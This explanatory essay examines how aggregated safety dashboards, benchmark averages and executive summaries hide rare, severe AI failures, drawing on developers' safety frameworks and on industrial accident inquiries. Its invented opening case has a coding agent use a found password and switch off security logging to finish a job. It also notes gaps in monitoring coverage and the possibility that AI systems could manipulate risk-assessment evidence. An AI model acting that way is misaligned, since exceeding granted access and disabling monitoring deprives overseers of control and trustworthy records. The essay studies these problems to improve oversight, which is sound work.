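# How summary safety reports hide rare, severe AI failures from decision makers

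## What a safety dashboard contains and who decides from it

A safety dashboard is a regular summary of safety measurements that staff prepare for the executives, launch committees and board members who approve, delay or stop an AI system's training, testing or release. These decision makers do not see the underlying records. Most of what they receive is aggregates, which are single numbers that summarize many observations, such as a mean test score, a total rate or a composite of several scores.

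A safety dashboard works well for common failures. If a chatbot gets a dosage wrong in one answer out of fifty, the monthly error rate will show it, and will also show whether last month's fix helped. Tail failures, which are rare among all uses of a system but severe when they happen, are harder to detect this way. A company's logs can record one completely and correctly without any number on the dashboard visibly changing.

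### From a log entry to a line on the board page

In an invented case, an AI company lets coding agents work on its own software. These agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by running commands on a computer. In March, one agent has to restart a stalled job. It finds an engineer's password in a configuration file, logs in with it and switches off the security logging that was slowing the job down. The job finishes, and the next morning an engineer notices that the logging is off and switches it back on before any intruder has used the gap. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused severe harm but did not.

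At this point the log contains each command, its time, and the text the agent produced. A person reading it would see the problem in a couple of minutes. But the company's agents ran 2 million sessions that month, too many for any team to read. That figure is the exposure, the number of uses, sessions or tests in which a failure could have occurred.

The monitoring team runs a classifier, a smaller AI model that sorts transcripts into categories, on 1.2 million of the 2 million sessions. Coverage, the share of the exposure that the company monitored or tested, is therefore 60%. Whatever happened in the other 800,000 sessions will not appear in any later figure. Companies have reasons to monitor less than 100%. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

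The classifier labels the password session, one of the 1.2 million, "unauthorised action". It gives the same label to 599 other sessions, most of them for things like opening a folder that the task did not call for. The amount of human review depends on the system's design. An October 2024 plan on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) says a cheap model could scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model, with human reviewers for edge cases. In the invented company, reviewers check a random 50 of the 600 sessions to see whether the classifier is accurate, so the password session has a one in twelve chance of being reviewed. It is not selected. A reviewer would have assigned it a severity level on a fixed scale of harm, here from S1 (minor) to S4 (severe), and would have had to choose whether to rate the harm that occurred or the harm an intruder could have done. Without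 that review, the session has only a label for the type of event, with no record of its severity.

A data analyst then divides 600 by 1.2 million and gets 0.05%, or five sessions in 10,000. Later steps use only this rate, not the sessions themselves. The risk team treats it as a key risk indicator (KRI), a measurable proxy for the level of a risk, with a threshold that calls for action. Last year the team defined the indicator's traffic-light status as green below 0.1%, amber up to 0.3% and red above that. March is green, and the arrow beside it shows an improvement from February's 0.06%. The colour then replaces the rate, and the coverage figure usually disappears too.

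The chief risk officer's staff merge this indicator with four others into one of twenty lines for the board, "Agent safety: green, improving." The line is correct by the company's own rules, and nobody involved has lied or been careless. Test transcripts go through the same steps before a launch, except that an evaluation team replaces the monitoring team and a pass rate replaces the incident rate.

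### Who decides at AI developers

The large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle the most severe risks. On reporting, these frameworks mainly cover reports for particular decisions, and cover the routine monthly page much less. Research has a similar gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews risk management stage by stage but leaves out recording and reporting to keep the work manageable. The frameworks are still the best public evidence of who reads which reports.

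OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires automated tests of every covered model before deployment. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different departments, appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study by human experts. A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers the protections and the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above them and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Not For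 Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, points out that OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. How well they can carry out that duty depends on what they are given to read.

Some of this is changing. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation in May, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the company was rewriting it by August. It is also unclear who now does the assessments. Constantin relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Decisions are also moving to earlier stages. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier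 run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

Anthropic involves its board at a different stage. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in who sits on the board, receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism only after those two officials approve the report. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' systems pose similar risks anyway.

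A Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). A council of senior managers and Alphabet board members advises on longer-term risks and opportunities. The governance section of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a single paragraph that names no deciding body, and a commentator's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it thin. Outsiders cannot tell from that section what information the forum's members see when they approve a release.

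### Thresholds fixed in advance

All three companies tie these decisions to thresholds that they write down before the results come in. The industry's reasoning, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), is that without thresholds, decisions about safety measures become ad hoc and it gets harder to weigh benefits against risks. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do that would make severe harm more likely. The Forum concedes that capability is an indirect proxy for risk, but developers use it because risk itself, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, is still very hard to estimate for these systems. The research group METR compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine had capability thresholds and nine had conditions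 for halting a deployment.

OpenAI assesses dangerous capabilities in two steps. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that staff choose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous capability. The Safety Advisory Group then weighs the test results with all the other evidence. A finding of "High" means that safeguards must be in place before deployment, and a finding of "Critical" means that they are also required during development. The first Critical finding came on September 1, 2026, and changed what OpenAI had to do, as a threshold set in advance should. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that its model Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them without a human directing each step.

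Developers can still change fixed thresholds. Google sets "alert thresholds" a little below its critical levels as an early warning. When a model reaches one, staff may update the alert threshold if they judge that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. Anthropic relies more on judgment. Its first policy included a commitment to pause if adequate protections were not ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. In the current version, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In February 2026 it also admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had passed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". This reliance on judgment makes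 decision makers more dependent on whoever wrote the assessment.

A capability threshold would also not have helped with the password session, because it concerns what a model could do at its best, not something a model did once on an ordinary day. For such events, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for monitoring after launch and an incident plan under which staff determine severity and notify internal teams. The systemic risks it covers include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Much harm that any company would call severe falls below those figures, and whether a board hears of it depends on incident handling and the dashboard.

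### Uncertainty absorption

In *Organizations* (1958), a founding work of organisation theory, James March and Herbert Simon called the general process uncertainty absorption. People draw conclusions from a body of evidence and pass the conclusions upward without the evidence. The recipient can distrust a conclusion but can seldom check it. March and Simon argued that whoever summarises closest to the facts therefore has a large influence on the decision, whatever their formal rank. They also expected summarising to start nearer the source when the material is complex and the organisation has no good shared vocabulary for it, as is largely the case with agent transcripts.

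In the invented company, each step settled a doubt that a careful person could have raised. The classifier gave the agent's action a single label, which settled whether it was harmful or merely untidy. Anyone who treats 0.05% as the rate for all the company's agents assumes that the 800,000 unmonitored sessions resemble the others. Staff considered whether the 0.1% threshold was sensible only once, in a meeting last year. The page that reaches the board includes none of these doubts, and a director has no particular reason to ask about them.

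The frameworks contain partial remedies. OpenAI's staff must add to the Capabilities Report any noteworthy observations that bear on how to interpret the results, and the Safeguards Report should list notable limitations of its information. Anthropic sends the internal criticism upward with the report and shares the unredacted text with at least 200 employees, any of whom might recognise an omission. Anthropic's arrangement looks stronger, because an observation reaches OpenAI's report only if someone lower down has already judged it noteworthy. March and Simon were writing about people absorbing uncertainty, but a model now does the first and largest part of that work. Anthropic expects that AI systems may also come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and assessors would then have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence.

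### The case for summaries

Boards need uncertainty absorption because directors cannot review the evidence themselves. Reading all 1.2 million monitored sessions at one minute each would take 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's working time. Even the 600 flagged sessions would take 50 hours at five minutes each, which is more time than directors have when they meet for one day each quarter. Most directors also could not interpret a page of shell commands, and they have hired people who can.

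Summary numbers have uses besides saving time. The drop from 0.06% to 0.05% is evidence about whether the company's agents are behaving better, and reading individual transcripts would not reveal it. Comparisons between months, models or products need a number that staff compute the same way each time. OpenAI gives its more frequent releases as a reason for relying on automated tests that scale, with periodic deeper studies to check them. A number with a threshold is also harder to dismiss than a paragraph of prose, which matters when a launch date is close and the people in the meeting want to ship.

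Single events can mislead as badly as averages. If the board had seen only the password transcript, the directors would have known that an agent switched off the company's security logging, and they might well have halted the whole programme that afternoon. But they would have needed a rate, an exposure and a coverage figure to know whether this was the first such case in 2 million sessions or the fortieth, and whether the problem was getting better or worse.

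## How averaging removes a severe failure from the figures

A board that receives the rate, the exposure and the coverage can still miss a tail failure, because a single rate mixes failures of very different kinds. In an invented example, a large developer's agents run 20 million sessions a month. Its safety dashboard has one KRI for them, the total failure rate, which is green below 0.12%. The developer monitors every session and reviewers give every failure the right severity level, so incomplete monitoring and misclassification don't affect the arithmetic.

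| | Month A | Month B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (minor) | 20,000 | 17,000 | −15% |
| S2 | 2,000 | 1,800 | −10% |
| S3 | 100 | 140 | +40% |
| S4 (severe) | 1 | 6 | sixfold |
| All failures | 22,101 | 18,946 | −14% |
| Total failure rate | 0.1105% | 0.0947% | −14% |
| Traffic-light status | green | green | |

The board receives only the last two rows, from which it would conclude that agent safety was fine in month A and improved by a seventh in month B.

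### Averaging over severities

Every failure adds one to the total, so an agent opening the wrong folder counts as much as an agent deleting a customer's only copy of its records. S1 failures make up about 90% of the total in both months, so the KRI mainly measures minor failures. The five extra S4 failures raised it by 0.000025 percentage points, which is too little to see in a rate with four decimal places, while S1 failures fell by 3,000, which is 600 times the rise in S4 failures. If everything else in month B stayed the same, the status would not turn amber until there were 5,060 S4 failures.

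Small counts need care. If the underlying danger had not changed and seven S4 failures fell at random across two equal months, six or more would land in month B about 6% of the time. That is unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the danger grew. The rise in S3 failures from 100 to 140 is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a rise that large less than 1% of the time. A careful risk officer would therefore show the board both rows and have someone read the six cases, rather than announce that the agents had become six times as dangerous.

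The total is also correct. There were 3,155 fewer failures, and customers probably noticed. Both trends could have the same cause, such as an update that makes agents less clumsy but more persistent when something blocks them. In at least one real training run, the rate of misbehaviour stayed flat while its severity rose.

This developer could at least print the missing rows, because its reviewers had recorded severity. Many safety tests do not record it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for comparing models. Of these, 166 used a pass or fail rate as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. The team coded the benchmarks by hand and treats the counts as indicative, not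 exact. If a test records only pass or fail, people further up the reporting chain can learn how severe a failure was only by going back to the transcripts.

### Averaging over categories

A launch committee might see one score that averages ten categories of safety test, such as privacy, self-harm and cyberattacks. If a model scores 99.5% in nine of them and 92% in the tenth, its average is 98.75%. The model fails 8% of the time in the weak category, sixteen times as often as in the others, but the committee would see the same score for a model that got 98.75% in every category.

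In any average over groups, a change of *d* in a group with weight *w* moves the average by *w* × *d*. Here *w* is one tenth, so a shortfall of 7.5 points in one category lowers the average by 0.75 points. Small gains elsewhere can cancel a large loss: if the nine good categories rose to 100% and the weak one fell to 87.5%, the average would still be 98.75%.

Averages can also rank two models in the wrong order for a particular use. AIR 2024 is a safety benchmark organised around regulatory risk categories, and Yu and colleagues reproduce its scores for several 2024 models. Claude 3 Opus looks slightly safer than Claude 3 Haiku overall, having refused 84.4% of harmful requests compared with Haiku's 82.7%. But Opus failed to refuse 31.2% of requests for sexual content, compared with 19.4% for Haiku. A committee choosing between them for a children's product by overall score would have picked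 the worse one for that purpose.

An average can also rise without much improvement in the weakest category. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests visual perception, a capability rather than a safety property, but its results show the same pattern. Accuracy on counting objects ranged from only 4.6% to 27.5% across models, even as overall accuracy rose. GPT-6-Astra, though stronger overall, did worse than Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour.

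### Averaging over users

Suppose the agents fail in 5% of sessions for a small group of users who account for 1% of traffic, and in 0.01% of sessions for everyone else. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.01%, or about 0.06%, which is half the green limit in the two-month example. At 20 million sessions a month, the small group has 10,000 failures in 200,000 sessions, while everyone else has 1,980 failures in 19.8 million. The group's failure rate is 500 times everyone else's, and it could rise to 11% before the status turned amber.

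Unlike a test category, a group of users like this one may have no name, because nobody has noticed what its members have in common. They might share a language, an unusual software setup or a medical condition, and the developer may not record any of these.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues at MIT (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for hidden groups without labels of any kind. Earlier research had found that models that score better on familiar data usually also score better on data from a new source, such as a different hospital. The best average score would then be a good guide to choosing a model for new settings too. The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which of the new examples each model got right. They then used an optimisation program to search for sets of new examples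 on which the pattern reversed, so that models with better familiar scores did worse.

It found such sets in all seven of the main comparisons, and they made up between 6% and 75% of the new data. The largest came from chest X-rays. The researchers trained 1,800 models to detect abnormal findings in images from four collections, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the new images, the correlation between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on new ones was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a subset of 55,000 images it was −0.60, so the positive overall correlation must have come from the other 16,000 or so.

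One dataset of wildlife photographs suggests a cause. The images where the pattern reversed included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest included bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. A model that learns to rely on daylight will do well on most photographs and badly on those taken at night.

The team tried to rule out more ordinary explanations. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the program had not just collected hard or mislabelled images. The final correlations came from models that were not used in the search. However, because the program searched for the worst subset it could find, the results show that such groups exist but give little indication of how often a developer would encounter one.

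MIT EECS's article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* claims more than the study's data support. It quotes co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages are based on a cutoff correlation of −0.3, which is only a loose tendency for models that do better on average to do worse on that data. The study used image classifiers and small text models. When the researchers tried vision-language models, which handle text and images together and are closer to today's chatbots, the reversal did not appear. They warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because those models may already have been trained on the images.

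In the X-ray results, a dashboard with a routine breakdown by diagnosis might have shown nothing alarming. One label that differed between the subset and the full set, a group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs, applied to 68% of the images in the subset and 61% of all the new images.

### Averaging over repeated attempts

A model can answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. An average over all its answers does not distinguish a model that is slightly unreliable on every question from one that is very unreliable on a few.

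*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The usual single-try score is the share of answers that are right. A stricter score counts a family as correct only if the model answers all four variants correctly four times each, so one mistake in 16 answers fails the whole family (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter score. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter score. The weakest of the 18 models got 18.6% of families entirely right.

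Part of that drop occurs because any error rate above zero compounds over 16 answers. If each of Astra's answers had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would get all 16 right about 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time. Its errors must therefore cluster in a small number of families, and a rough calculation suggests that about one answer in four is wrong in those families. The 97.8% figure would badly mislead a user whose work depends on one of those questions.

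Clustered errors are easier to design around than errors scattered at random, because a developer can find the weak spots and fix them or keep the model away from them. Kelly and colleagues, for example, traced 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. Random errors would be especially hard to design around in agents. Rojas (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with a single-try score of 96% to 98% can still fail most tasks that have many steps. At 97% per step, a model would fail more than half of 23-step tasks if its errors were independent and it had no chance to correct them.

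The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. According to Faisal, the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so many people would probably fail the 16-answer rule too. Mistakes on the exam, such as miscounting mugs, are also harmless. The exam is evidence about how averages treat unreliability, but to measure severe failures, a developer would have to run the same kind of repeated test on tasks where a mistake matters.

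### Weighting by prevalence

Test designers decide how many questions go into each category, and the mix rarely resembles what people ask in practice. Yu and colleagues propose correcting for this by multiplying the failure rate in each category by that category's share of real queries. They take the shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. The result estimates how often each type of harmful answer would occur per query in ordinary use.

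An estimate of the total burden of potential harm can help a regulator who has time to examine only one of two services with the same failure rate. In a separate test by the same team, on replies to American teenagers' mental-health messages, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good reply in 12.5% of cases about suicide attempts that caused injury. The estimated monthly burden was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. The team stresses that these burden figures are illustrative estimates, not observed harm.

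The burden estimate includes a severity score, but the simpler correction does not. Without severity, weighting by prevalence pushes rare, severe harms further down the list. On AIR 2024, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 19.4% of requests for sexual content, a ninefold difference. (The published self-harm scores all fit a set of 90 prompts, in which case 2.2% is two failures.) Self-harm made up 0.05% of the WildChat queries and sexual content 5.93%. After weighting, the expected failures per query are about 0.00001 for self-harm and 0.0115 for sexual content, about a thousandfold difference.

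That order may be wrong. The two harms would rank equally if a failed reply about self-harm were on average 1,000 times as bad as a failed refusal of sexual content. Most failed replies about self-harm probably lead to nothing, but a few could contribute to a death, so reasonable people could disagree about whether the true ratio is above or below 1,000. Anyone who ranks risks by the weighted figure alone, however, is treating the two failures as equally bad, probably without meaning to.

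The two-month example has the same flaw because its failures come from real sessions, so they already reflect how often each kind of task occurs. Even the best possible prevalence-weighted benchmark would have predicted a total rate of 0.0947% for month B, and the board would have learned no more about the six S4 failures than it did from its dashboard. Deliberate misuse is even harder to measure this way, because the worst requests may come from a handful of people, and a sample of a million queries may contain none of those requests. Their estimated prevalence would then be zero, so they would add nothing to the weighted figure, however often the model would comply with them.

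Yu and colleagues write that a frequent but mild harm "may matter less than a rare but catastrophic one", and in a further calculation they multiply failure rate and prevalence by severity. Severity weights are difficult to choose, and the calculation can still hide rare, severe failures if someone uses a typical value for severity.

The team's worked example estimates the yearly copyright liability of a service that handles about 3.65 million queries a year. It assumes a 0.6% failure rate, a 1% share of relevant queries and a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit or payment. With a loss of $31,591 per case, the expected liability is roughly $10,000 a year. The team calculated the $31,591 by averaging the logarithms of 202 court awards, which gives something close to a typical award. An award two standard deviations higher on that scale is about $2.9 million. An expected loss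 requires the ordinary average, which counts the few enormous awards in full. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the ordinary average is around $400,000, and the expected liability is about 13 times the team's estimate. The team deliberately used typical severity to estimate a baseline rather than a worst case.

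## What accident investigations in other industries found about summary indicators

An average can hide a severe failure, but arithmetic alone cannot show whether real decision makers have missed one for that reason. Accident investigators can find out by comparing what senior people read with the records further down the organisation. Inquiries into a refinery explosion, a lost space shuttle, a bank's trading loss and a corroded nuclear reactor all found that evidence of danger had existed well beforehand. Some of this evidence never reached the people who could have acted on it, and they did not act on some of the evidence they did receive.

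### Texas City: falling injury rates

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a 170-foot tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without draining any. The tower's gauge showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling, and a backup alarm failed to go off. Liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). At the agency's urging, BP funded a second inquiry by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel. The panel examined safety management at all five of BP's US refineries, not the cause of the explosion.

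BP's executives judged refinery safety mainly by injury rates, such as the number of recordable injuries per 100 workers per year. These rates mostly reflect falls and other accidents that hurt one person at a time. They measure little of process safety (the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions) because major explosions are too rare to affect them. Deaths also had little effect, because the standard American rate leaves them out and BP's own version counted a death the same as an injury. In July 2004, two months after a contractor died in a fall at the refinery, its managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business. Two more workers died after an accident there that September.

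The Baker Panel's figures show that the two kinds of safety were developing very differently. A leak here is what the industry calls a loss of containment, in which material escapes from the pipe or vessel that should hold it.

| | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in injury frequency, all of BP | −20% | −16% | −6% |
| Leaks at Texas City | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Overdue inspections at Texas City, year end | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |

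BP's board committee responsible for safety received the injury figures. In 2003 the company's safety staff told the committee they would also start monitoring leaks and overdue inspections, but later annual reports to the committee discussed neither. Leaks at Texas City rose 52% in two years.

Adding one process safety indicator might not have been enough. Overdue inspections fell by 22% in 2003 while leaks rose by almost a quarter, so a committee that saw only the inspection backlog would have concluded that the refinery was getting safer. The refineries also counted overdue inspections differently. One counted every overdue measuring point on its pipes, while another counted whole piping systems, each with many points. A third reported almost no overdue inspections, but the panel's consultants found several vessels and many piping inspections overdue.

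The refinery's computers held more specific warnings. The liquid in the same tower had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of start-ups over the previous five years. Operators did not report these events, managers did not review the computer history, and a program that should have alerted managers was not fully working. The vent stack had also released flammable material in eight earlier incidents. Staff recorded five of them as environmental releases and did not enter the other three in any BP database.

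BP's Texas City refinery stood out when safety was measured by financial losses instead of injuries. In an August 2004 presentation, the refinery's process safety manager told plant managers that the site accounted for $136 million of process safety losses so far that year, over 90% of the total for all BP's refineries. The process safety manager also pointed out that process safety was easy to ignore because serious accidents were infrequent.

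Under the system that the Baker Panel described, each refinery manager wrote an annual safety report. Refining staff combined these into one report for all BP's refineries worldwide, which no longer gave separate figures for each refinery. The refining and marketing business then produced its own summary, and a company-wide report for the board committee followed.

Some individual events were still reported. For example, the committee's report for 2003 mentioned a fire at Texas City in early 2004. (The Chemical Safety Board found that safety reports to executives and the board did not mention the refinery's three major accidents, so the two inquiries may have been looking at different documents.) But the committee had no refinery-level figures that would have shown whether the fire was part of a trend. The report instead showed that major incidents related to equipment integrity had fallen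 from 63 to 37 across the company. A fall that large is unlikely to be chance alone, but leaks at Texas City increased over the same period. The panel criticised BP for relying on year-to-year changes in such infrequent events.

BP's safety vice-president for refining told the Chemical Safety Board that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates had improved. The refinery's 2003–2004 bonus plan encouraged the same focus, since the injury rate was its only safety measure. After managers dropped the completion of process safety tasks from the bonus formula in 2003, the completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004.

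But executives had other information. A 2002 study, which BP shared with executives in London, described "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". In February 2005 the refinery's managers briefed two visiting vice-presidents on a survey of 1,080 employees, including their concerns about the plant's condition, budget cuts and pressure to keep producing. After three accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, BP had also acknowledged that injury figures, its main indicator, could "provide a false sense of security".

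The Baker Panel found that executives either did not receive refinery-specific warnings or did not respond effectively to them, but it left open which failure mattered more. The Chemical Safety Board's evidence suggests that the two failures were connected. The injury rates left out the leaks and also gave executives a reason to discount warnings that reached them by other routes. This is also a concern for anyone designing a safety dashboard, because a green status can make a separate warning less convincing.

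The panel recommended that managers, executives and the board all receive a mix of leading and lagging process safety indicators. Leading indicators, such as overdue inspections, are meant to give warning before an accident, while lagging indicators, such as leaks, count failures that have already happened. The panel also wanted an independent monitor to report to the board annually for at least five years, which would give directors information from outside the management chain. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety and to improve incident reporting. In 2006 the board committee began tracking six process safety measures. But its report for 2005, the year of the explosion, noted that performance "excluding the Texas City incident" was consistent with BP's historical improvement.

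### Columbia: a reassuring slide

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank about 80 seconds after launch and damaged the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, Boeing engineers analysed the strike and briefed NASA managers with slides.

One of these slides, reproduced in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), had a title suggesting that earlier tests left a margin of safety. Its last line gave the estimated size of the foam that hit Columbia as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. Because the foam was about 640 times as large as the test pieces, the tests could offer little reassurance, but a manager who read only the title would not have known about the difference in size.

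The investigators concluded that explanations and supporting information drop out as findings pass from analysts to middle managers and then to senior leaders. They wrote, in a passage quoted in the blog post *PowerPoint*, that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising it dealt with a life-threatening situation. They had been surprised to receive slides from NASA instead of technical reports. They treated the slides as an example of NASA's poor technical communication, and their explanation of the accident covered much more than the slides.

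NASA's managers also had a chance to hear about the uncertainty in person. According to The Cynefin Co, engineering manager Don McCormack was presenting the unknown risks of the foam strike at a meeting on January 24 when Linda Ham, who was leading the discussion, cut him off. Ham repeatedly said that the foam raised no safety-of-flight concern. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found this "pattern of acceptance" throughout the shuttle programme, which tolerated foam problems without enough engineering justification.

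According to the Cynefin Co's account, both the investigators and a later review group judged technical reports better than slides for engineering work. A report might have put the difference in size where managers would notice it, but it is less clear that this would have changed the outcome of that meeting, since Ham already seems to have been confident that the foam was harmless.

### JPMorgan: warnings that reached managers

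JPMorgan Chase lost $6.2 billion on complex financial instruments in 2012, in what the press called the London Whale trades. The warnings reached people who could act. Staff routinely reported the portfolio's many breaches of its risk limits to managers, risk personnel and traders, according to a passage from the Senate investigation in Common Dreams (2013). The breaches did not lead to an in-depth review. In February 2012, one risk measure projected that the bank could lose $6.3 billion on the trades, but a key risk manager dismissed the projection as "garbage", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*.

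The bank also introduced a new model for value-at-risk, an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. A *Common Dreams* commentary hostile to the bank argues that the new model was part of an effort to cover up the breaches. According to Treasury & Risk (2013), the Senate investigators wrote that staff had "targeted" the bank's risk models, and described a culture in which people routinely disregarded breaches and often criticised or played down risk measures.

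Changing an indicator's formula, whatever the motive, can bring it back within its limit even if no one sells any positions. Similarly, if a team changes how a dashboard defines a failure and the status turns from red to green, decision makers need to see the old and new figures side by side. Otherwise, they may mistake the new definition for an improvement in the system.

Poor presentation does not fully explain what happened at JPMorgan. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the investigation, said the trading operation "hid losses, dodged oversight and misinformed the public" (Los Angeles Times, 2013). If Levin was right, some people were controlling what others could learn, and they could have manipulated a clearer summary too.

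Besides its recommendations on indicators, the Senate subcommittee wanted regulators to make banks identify internal investment portfolios that held derivatives above a certain size, and to test periodically whether the banks' hedges worked, according to MLex's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). These steps would make regulators less dependent on a bank's own choice of risk measure.

### Davis-Besse: an assumption about leaks

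In 2002, inspections at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio revealed that boric acid had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The lid held, so this was a near miss. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that a task force of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that the damage was preventable. The task force found that the NRC, the plant's owner and the industry had not properly followed up on earlier operating experience, and that the owner had not ensured that safety issues got enough attention. It also found that the NRC had left known or available information out of its assessments of the reactor's safety.

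That omission resembles the one at BP, where leak figures existed but did not appear in the reports to the board committee. But the task force's other findings are about attention and follow-up, so Davis-Besse is weaker evidence than Texas City that summary indicators themselves mislead people.

The Davis-Besse case is evidence of how long an old judgment can last. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* reports that in 1993 the nuclear industry judged that leaks from nozzles in a reactor lid were unlikely to cause extensive corrosion, because staff would detect a leak before it did much damage, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agreed. That judgment depended on inspections finding the leaks. If inspectors miss a leak, the records look the same as if there were none, and the risk still looks low.

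The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* reports that the task force made 51 recommendations and that senior NRC managers endorsed all but two. A dashboard has a similar problem, because a row of zeros under "severe failures" may mean that there were none or that the monitoring did not detect them. Readers can tell which only if they have evidence of how well the monitoring works.

### Normalization of deviance

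A more complete report will not help much if its readers have already come to accept the danger. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996), sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, explains how this happens. Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the process in which people repeatedly see evidence that something is wrong and gradually come to treat it as acceptable.

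The problem on Challenger was the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Engineers found damage to the seals after earlier flights. They acknowledged the problem, reviewed the evidence, tried a fix and formally accepted the remaining risk. The shuttle then flew again and returned safely, which seemed to confirm their decision. Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted rather than with the original design standard, so the amount of damage considered acceptable could grow a lot over several years without anyone deciding that it should.

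Vaughan also explains why the warnings were hard to recognize at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage might follow one with damage. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed so unusual that engineers did not expect them to recur. Others became routine, which made the shuttle seem predictable. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) reports that hours before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, warned that cold weather could endanger the seals but lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers.

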